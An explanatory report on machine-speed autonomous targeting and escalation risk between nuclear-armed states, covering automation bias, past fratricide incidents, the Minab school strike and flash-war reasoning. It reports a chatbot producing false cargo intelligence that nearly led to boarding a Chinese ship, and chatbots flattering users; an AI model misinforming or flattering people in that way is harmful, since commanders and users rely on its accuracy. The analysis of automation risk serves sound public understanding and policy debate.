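# Machine-speed autonomous targeting and the risk of escalation between nuclear-armed states

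## What do autonomous targeting, machine speed and nuclear escalation mean?

Autonomous targeting is the use of software and machines to find military targets, choose among them and attack them, with little or no human involvement at each step. Armed forces want it because it is fast and keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link to a human operator. If two nuclear-armed states clash and both rely on systems that act faster than people can check them, a small mistake might grow into a war that no leader chose, and in the worst case a nuclear one.

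Suppose two nuclear-armed navies are patrolling the same disputed strait. Both have drones in the air and automated guns and missiles to protect their ships. A drone from one side turns sharply in bad weather, and the software on the other side's destroyer misidentifies it as an incoming missile and shoots it down. The drone's owner has programmed the rest of the swarm to return fire, so several drones hit the destroyer's radar within seconds. The destroyer's sister ships then fire missiles at the command post on shore that directs the swarm, which also relays messages to submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The leaders on that side lose contact with the submarines and have to judge whether a much larger attack has begun, while officers on both sides are still trying to establish what the first shot was.

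Machine-speed autonomous targeting has never led to escalation between nuclear-armed states. Whether it could do so depends on how much of an attack machines carry out alone, whether people can stop them in time, how close the fighting comes to nuclear forces, and what leaders do in the minutes they have left to decide.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps in a strike the kill chain. A person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it (as an enemy tank and not a tractor, say), decide whether to attack it and with what, carry out the strike, and assess whether it worked. Machines now do part of the work at every step, though their share varies widely.

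Finding targets depends heavily on software. Ukraine's Delta battlefield management system, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn up by volunteers, combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Automatic target recognition, which helps with identification, and software that helps a drone navigate to its target are already routine in Ukraine. Delta also runs AI analysis on live video, which can help a unit judge the result of a strike.

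People still mostly make the decision to attack, but software does more and more of the preparation. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which drew on internal documents seen by Bloomberg.

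Drone strikes take a lot of labour, which explains much of this push. CSIS counts three to six people for one first-person-view drone, which is steered through its onboard camera: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war. An army that wants to fly many more drones must find more people or automate their jobs.

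### Weapons, advice and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The main American rulebook, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses essentially this definition, as does *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). Because the definition depends on what the human does, the same drone can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and a remotely piloted aircraft in another. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls this lack of agreement a critical gap that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed.

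Russia's V2U drone is the closest thing to an autonomous attack drone in the current fighting. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but says in the same analysis that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from navigating to choosing strikes on its own, so the label deserves some caution.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person gives the order to strike. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use for intelligence and targeting. The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a programme of record in March 2026. Some systems only describe the situation, some predict what an enemy will do, and some propose a course of action. Even a system that only describes the situation can make a commander more likely to order a strike, because it selects which facts appear on the screen and how prominently.

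A weapon has a human in the loop when a person must approve each attack, as the commander does in the Ukrainian drone teams. It has a human on the loop when the machine starts attacks itself while a person watches and can stop them. The Phalanx gun on US warships, a last defence against incoming missiles, works this second way in its automatic mode. It searches, tracks and fires by itself, but the crew can stop it from firing. In that mode, Phalanx also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, though its task is narrow and its targets are mostly missiles and aircraft close to the ship.

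A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that talk of a loop falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. Nobody supervises a homing missile after launch; the human judgement came earlier, in the decision to fire it. The correction is fair, but a weapon that spends hours looking for ships leaves much more to chance after the human decision than a missile fired at one ship. The loop terms at least show whether anyone can still intervene.

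The distinction between software that advises and software that counts as a weapon is also changing. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that directs a force as well as the drone or missile that explodes. A program that reads sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and releases them without human approval has selected and attacked targets, even if each drone only follows instructions. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

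The Pentagon is seeking more money and a new command for autonomous warfare. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with a $225 million budget, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. In early October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners had near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

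### Machine speed

Machine speed is a pace of detection, decision and attack too fast for a person to check each step, so it has no fixed value in seconds. A gun that must hit a missile a few kilometres away fires too quickly for its crew to check any shot. A targeting program works more slowly, but it can still produce several hundred candidates a day for a team that can examine only fifty. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that military AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

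Speed also matters for decision-support systems because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out that even users who fully understand how a system works may be unable to assess its output when time is short or the data are complex. A person may therefore approve every strike after checking very few of them.

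### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including the use of nuclear weapons. Analysts classify it by what the people responsible intended and expected.

Deliberate escalation is a step a government takes to raise the stakes. A state losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt an offensive or frighten its enemy into ending the war.

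Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may only want to blind the conventional forces, while the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. The nearest real case with nuclear weapons came in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely signalled an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. If Soviet leaders had taken the alarm as genuine and fired, a technical fault would have started the war.

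In the illustration of the two navies, the destroyer's first shot is accidental and the strike on the command post is inadvertent. Between the two, opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate the fighting before anyone has decided to, which analysts call a flash war. These distinctions are easier to draw in hindsight than under fire, when a country knows only that it has been hit and has to guess why.

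### Why nuclear forces are sensitive to speed

Nuclear deterrence rests on the fear of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a nuclear attack for it to strike back. Submarines hidden at sea and missiles on trucks serve this purpose. Nuclear command and control must also survive, because the remaining missiles are of no use if the order to launch cannot reach them. It consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state learns of an attack, decides what to do and gives the order.

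Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. It holds as long as each state trusts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after being attacked. A government that thinks its weapons will not survive the next few hours has a reason to use them now, even if it is wrong.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when warned of an attack, before it lands. It lets a state fire missiles in fixed silos, whose positions the enemy knows, before they are destroyed, but it leaves a leader only minutes to decide and makes the decision depend on the sensors being right. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that Russia and the United States have this posture and France does not.

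Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in case an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. An enemy then can't hope to paralyse the state by killing its president, but more people can start a nuclear war, including some with poor information about what is happening. Normally, far fewer people have this authority. In France, Russia and the United States one leader makes the decision alone, while China may require the approval of a collective body.

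### The nine nuclear-armed states

The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage that a state could use after some preparation. The total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

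| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

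All these numbers are approximate, and they are getting harder to produce. The last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. South Korea has none, and in 2019 it was described as the only one of seven leading AI powers without them.

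In a crisis that lasts minutes, the number of warheads ready to fire matters more than the total. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. Missiles on high alert need not be launched on warning of an attack. A submarine at sea, for example, can hold its fire because it would probably survive a first strike.

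China and India have traditionally kept warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which delays any launch. That may be changing. Estimates of how many warheads each country has deployed are very uncertain, but the US Defense Department reports that Chinese missile units now practise firing before an enemy's missiles can hit their positions.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear forces to remain fairly secure even against an attacker with AI-enabled weapons, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Those states would have more reason to fear losing their entire arsenals in a first strike.

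### Conventional weapons close to nuclear forces

The main concern is conventional weapons that act fast near nuclear forces. In the two-navies illustration, the danger arises even though people keep full control of the nuclear weapons throughout, because the automated fighting nearby changes what those people see and how long they have to think. Whether a state would let a machine launch nuclear weapons is a separate question.

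Conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, aircraft, bases, satellites and communications. Specialists call this entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. In its yearbook summary, SIPRI (2026) ranks the growing overlap among the most destabilising developments in nuclear forces.

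Conventional strikes have already hit bases with known or probable nuclear roles. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones smuggled into the country over several months, and reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. A month earlier India had struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Neither attack led to nuclear use, and India and Pakistan both took steps to keep their conflict from escalating. In both cases, though, a government chose to attack and knew it had done so, whereas commanders in a flash war might not know that their own side had chosen to attack.

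## When do weapons outrun the people who oversee them?

Oversight can fail because an engagement ends in seconds or because there are too many targets to examine properly. In the first case, a navy, for example, can only decide beforehand what its guns may shoot at. In the second, a headquarters can hire more analysts or strike fewer targets.

### Seconds to defend a ship

Anti-ship missiles that skim the waves stay hidden behind the curve of the earth until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 40 seconds at twice the speed of sound.

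The crew can't use all of that time, because the radar has to confirm that it is following a real object, somebody has to identify the object, and the ship's own defensive missile has to fly out to meet it. If that missile misses, a gun such as Phalanx can fire only over the last two kilometres or so, which gives it about seven seconds against the slower missile and three against the faster one. Officers can switch on the automatic mode when they expect an attack and switch it off when friendly aircraft come near.

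Defences against ballistic missiles have a little longer to react. A missile fired from 300 kilometres away lands after four or five minutes, and the defenders see it for only part of its flight. National leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning of an incoming nuclear strike and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic glide weapons could cut that to less than ten minutes because they steer around sensors and so come into view late.

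### What people did with a few minutes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. When it did not answer radio warnings, Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to shoot.

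The Vincennes carried Aegis, the most advanced naval air-defence system of its day. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Fogarty's team concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

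During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the software misidentified them and the crews accepted the result. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had a poor picture of the airspace, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado had also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft.

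Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar but killed nobody. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that a false ballistic missile track prompted an order to bring the launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it could fire as soon as the launchers were ready, and by Scharre's account it did so without anyone ordering a launch.

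The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust its software. More human control would probably have helped in Kuwait. It is less clear that it would have helped on the Vincennes, where people had full control and misread a correct display. A minute did not give the Patriot crew enough time to find out that the label on their screen was wrong before they fired.

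### Too many targets to check

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best evidence so far on the volume of strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of software that generated hundreds of strike coordinates, according to Air Force Times, which drew on The Washington Post. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks and that Israel struck thousands more.

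Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said American forces in the Middle East used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The main platform was the Maven Smart System. The forces also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, as two sources confirmed in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. They used it despite a government-wide ban, announced after Anthropic had pressed for guardrails against its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not say exactly what Claude was doing.

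Checking ten thousand targets in four weeks would take a headquarters about 90 analysts, if a proper check takes two hours. That is an assumption, not a figure from the war, but it would give an analyst enough time to look at recent satellite images, compare them with the database entry and search for signs of civilians. Ten thousand targets in four weeks is about 15 an hour, day and night. At two hours per check, 30 analysts must be at work at any moment. Covering the full day in eight-hour shifts therefore takes about 90 people, with no allowance for days off.

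The defence analyst John Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, somewhat more than 10,000 in four weeks implies. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) also describes a US Air Force ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour with the help of AI.

| Pace of strikes | Targets per hour | Analysts at work at any moment | People needed for three shifts |
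|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 in four weeks | 15 | 30 | 90 |
| 500 a day | 21 | 42 | 125 |
| 1,000 on the first day | 42 | 83 | 250 |
| Air Force ambition | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Arquilla instead divides the day by 500 targets, which gives just under three minutes for each, or less than four seconds for the number the Air Force aims to reach. This makes the position in Iran look worse than it had to be, because it treats the whole headquarters as one person checking targets one after another. Even 250 analysts is a small number for armed forces with well over a million people in uniform. On these assumptions, the United States could have checked every target it struck in Iran, including on the first day, if it had assigned enough trained people to the work.

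With only thirty analysts, the first day's list would have allowed 43 minutes for each target, and with ten it would have allowed 14. Targeting staff are in fact scarce, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Maven Smart System grew. In a Los Angeles Times interview recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill such posts.

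Planners can spread much of this work over the months before a war, since bases and buildings stay where they are. Extra staff help little with targets that move. After the opening phase, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead could find and destroy them. AI Frontiers cites a military analysis that called this cycle a "90-second war". A two-hour check is too slow for such targets, so commanders must either accept a much quicker one or let some launchers escape. They then face the same shortage of time as a ship's crew with an incoming missile.

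### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Other counts of the dead reach about 180.

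The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and the American data on the site were old. Air Force Times relates that people who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency information, and that this information did not show the building was now a school. According to Arquilla, the data predated the school's opening a decade ago. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

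AI's role in the strike is less clear. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that had not been released. According to Erfan, officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's article puts more of the blame on AI than that list does.

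The two accounts are compatible. Based on what has come out so far, people left a wrong entry in a database and the targeting software passed it along; the software did not misidentify a school as a barracks from an image. But Erfan also describes commanders relying on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours, and during those hours somebody might have opened a recent image and seen a playground. Two hours per check may therefore be a modest assumption.

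The Minab school strike is weak evidence that machine speed makes oversight impossible. The building had stood there for years and nothing about it was urgent, so one analyst could have checked it in an afternoon weeks before the war. The strike is much better evidence that an organisation that values speed will skip checks it could have made. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian drone company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous targeting systems for the front, saw in the strike a danger he already knew from that kind of warfare.

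Cooper has insisted that humans approved the strike. It matters more whether any of them verified the target first, and the US government has been slow to say. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had released no results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By then the inquiry had been with a military command for months, while leaders held off ordering the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike, three sources told CNN (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). Arquilla states that nobody took the time to check the latest satellite feeds. That may well be right, but no official finding has publicly confirmed it.

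### Why reviewers stop checking

Giving reviewers more time only helps if they use it, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they will. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on this bias in a military setting, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After giving a first answer, some participants received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

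People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's supposed competence also affected how people treated the advice. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to be too trusting than no course would.

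The participants were members of the public, though, with no careers or lives at stake. Trained officers might do better, because they know what aircraft and their signatures look like, or worse, because they work tired and under time pressure. Trained Patriot crews still fired on friendly aircraft in 2003.

Newer research on chatbots has found similar effects. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and follow the AI even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper in February found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes both studies.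 Neither studied officers approving strikes, so the size of these effects in a real headquarters is unknown.

AI tools can discourage even experienced analysts from following the hunches that catch rare exceptions, according to a warning quoted in Defense One (2026). A school beside a military base is one such exception. Software that is right 99 times out of 100 repeatedly gives its users reason to stop checking. If an analyst insists on two hours to check a target that turns out to be correct, the time will look wasted to the commander.

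At the Washington hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, Oliverio reports. Their concern applies to autonomous weapons and to any other system in which a person has the final say over a recommendation that someone or something else has prepared.

Armed forces could measure how effective this final human review is. They could record how long reviewers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject, and insert known errors to see who catches them. If reviewers approve the planted errors, a commander has very little reason to rely on their approval, even if the rules require human judgement.

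### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had supplied the central claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets have retold it in detail.

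An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, wrote the report. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list, from the command's Hawaii-based Pacific branch, into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) quotes a former senior official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may be small.

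With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for military intelligence and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in that format, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Commanders thus received a chatbot's guess that looked like the work of the intelligence system, and they apparently did not know its source.

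The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, according to a CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot that got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. The accounts do not name these officials or explain what made them look again. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

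The US government has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story therefore relies on four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. Boarding a merchant ship is a hostile act, but China could have responded in many ways short of fighting.

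The episode unfolded at human speed. An analyst typed a question, colleagues read the answer, commanders made a plan and crews took off, and at every stage there was time to ask how anyone knew what was in the hold. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, rightly stresses that the language model misled the military under direct human supervision. The same supervision also caught the error, though very late and perhaps by luck. An automated defence acting on an equally false identification would have fired before anyone could check it.

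The next such report may not be checked either. Military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output, according to CNN reporting summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Officials who favour rapid adoption argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China.

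American intelligence has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks, until inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals.

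## How could two sides' automated forces escalate against each other?

Most of the mistakes described so far ended after one attack because no machine on the other side automatically fired back. If both sides have such machines, a mistaken shot could start a flash war. None has happened, so concern about one rests on reasoning about how the machines would interact and on a comparison with financial markets, where trading programs have already triggered each other's trades.

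### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who wrote about the Patriot accidents, made an early version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), by a physicist and a political scientist, then applied it to crises between major powers.

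Testing cannot rule out escalation, because a country can test its weapons only against its own aircraft and its best guess at an enemy's behaviour. The enemy keeps its real software secret because, as Scharre points out, an opponent that can predict what an autonomous weapon will do can also trick it. Two rivals might both be safer if each knew how the other's systems would react, but neither can disclose this without making its weapons easier to trick. Inspections would not help much. Altmann and Sauer expect no state to open its weapons software to inspectors, and a state that did could change the software back within minutes after they left.

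The two systems therefore interact for the first time in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms of drones deployed close to each other when both governments think war may break out. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may lose its chance to fire. One swarm's software mistakes the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, or an abrupt turn for the start of an attack, and the swarm fires. The other swarm is now under attack and fires back as its designers intended. From then on, the fighting can escalate without any further error by either system.

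Even systems on the same side can interact in unexpected ways, as an American F-16 and a Patriot battery did in 2003. The United States owned both and could have tested them together as much as it wanted.

Officers who saw the fighting grow would presumably try to stop it, but they would first have to understand it. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are unavoidable in the long run when a system is complex and one fault leads quickly to the next. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had reacted, but none of this dealt with the cause. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck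 open. Two opposing headquarters would have a harder task, because each would see only its own half of the problem and would be under attack.

Scharre also worries that thousands of weapons running the same software could misidentify the same thing in the same way at the same moment. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so, because people make different mistakes.

Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons, since an opponent without them cannot reply automatically. They doubt that many serious military powers will remain without such weapons, because autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and possible to steal. Later writing on AI safety has repeated the argument without adding much evidence. Both *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) support it with the 2010 stock market "flash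 crash", the same example that Scharre, Altmann and Sauer used.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and shares, investigated the crash together and published their findings in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Share indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent that day. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

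High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions for long, so at about 2:41 they began selling, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, and because the first program tied its sales to volume, it sold faster. It finished the order in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the firm behind the order had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

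The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute them (IFM 2011). When trading resumed, more buyers had come forward, and the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the original program kept selling for several more minutes. This suggests that the loss of buyers had contributed as much to the fall as the sale itself.

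Many individual shares fell much further than the index. Unlike a missile strike, a trade can be reversed, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from what the shares had been worth moments before, including some at a cent or less.

Investigators still disagree about the cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a CFTC official held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to Scharre, independent researchers have found several causes acting together, and most analysts agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse. That effect is enough to support the comparison with war. The trader's manipulation makes the comparison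 more worrying, since an enemy has far stronger reasons to manipulate the other side's software. Regulators also had a record of every trade, whereas two governments would have much less evidence of who started a few minutes of automated fighting at sea.

The evidence for the pause is good but comes from a single afternoon. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news were moving prices. The crash began without any such news, so buyers had good reason to return once they had time to look at the price. Governments in a military crisis would already have a serious dispute that a short pause would not resolve.

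### How the size of a reply changes the outcome

An exchange of fire grows or dies away depending on how strongly each side replies. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's software answers every attack with 1.2 times the force it received. An attack with 1 unit of force draws a reply of 1.2 units, and the first side answers that with 1.44. Each round trip, in which both sides reply once, therefore multiplies the force by 1.44, and ten round trips multiply it by about 38. If each side instead answers with 0.9 times the force it received, ten round trips reduce the force to about 12 per cent of its starting level.

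| Reply to each unit of force | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 | 3,325 |

The force grows if the product of the two sides' reply rates is more than one. If one side replies at 0.8 and the other at 1.2, the product is 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies down even though one side always hits back harder. One careful government can therefore in principle prevent a runaway exchange without any agreement with its rival, though it may still suffer a good deal of damage. When both sides reply at 0.9, for example, the attacks eventually total ten times the first one.

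The danger of escalation comes from automated systems that strike back at the source of an attack. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already do this, and that they blur the line between defence and offence. A purely defensive weapon such as the Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile but does not fire on the ship that launched it, so two fleets armed only with such guns could not start a flash war, however fast the guns were.

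The table does not include speed. The force grows 38-fold in ten round trips, which take three minutes and 20 seconds if each lasts 20 seconds, or ten days if each lasts a day. Altmann and Sauer mention a real case of the slow kind, in which two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed it and worked out that one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other charged about 1.27 times as much as the first. The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent with each round of changes, roughly once a day, so a $100 book would have passed $23 million in about seven and a half weeks. The price kept rising until a person intervened.

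Speed matters because people can change the rule for responding during a slow exchange. Leaders who see the fighting grow from one day to the next can order a weaker reply or none. In a three-minute exchange, they would have had to choose the right reply beforehand, for a situation they had probably not foreseen. People also cope well with vague instructions. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre gave the example of telling soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. A soldier can make sense of that order even though it doesn't specify how many shots are too many. A programmer has to turn it into instructions a weapon can follow, and Scharre doubts that AI systems will understand the consequences as a soldier would.

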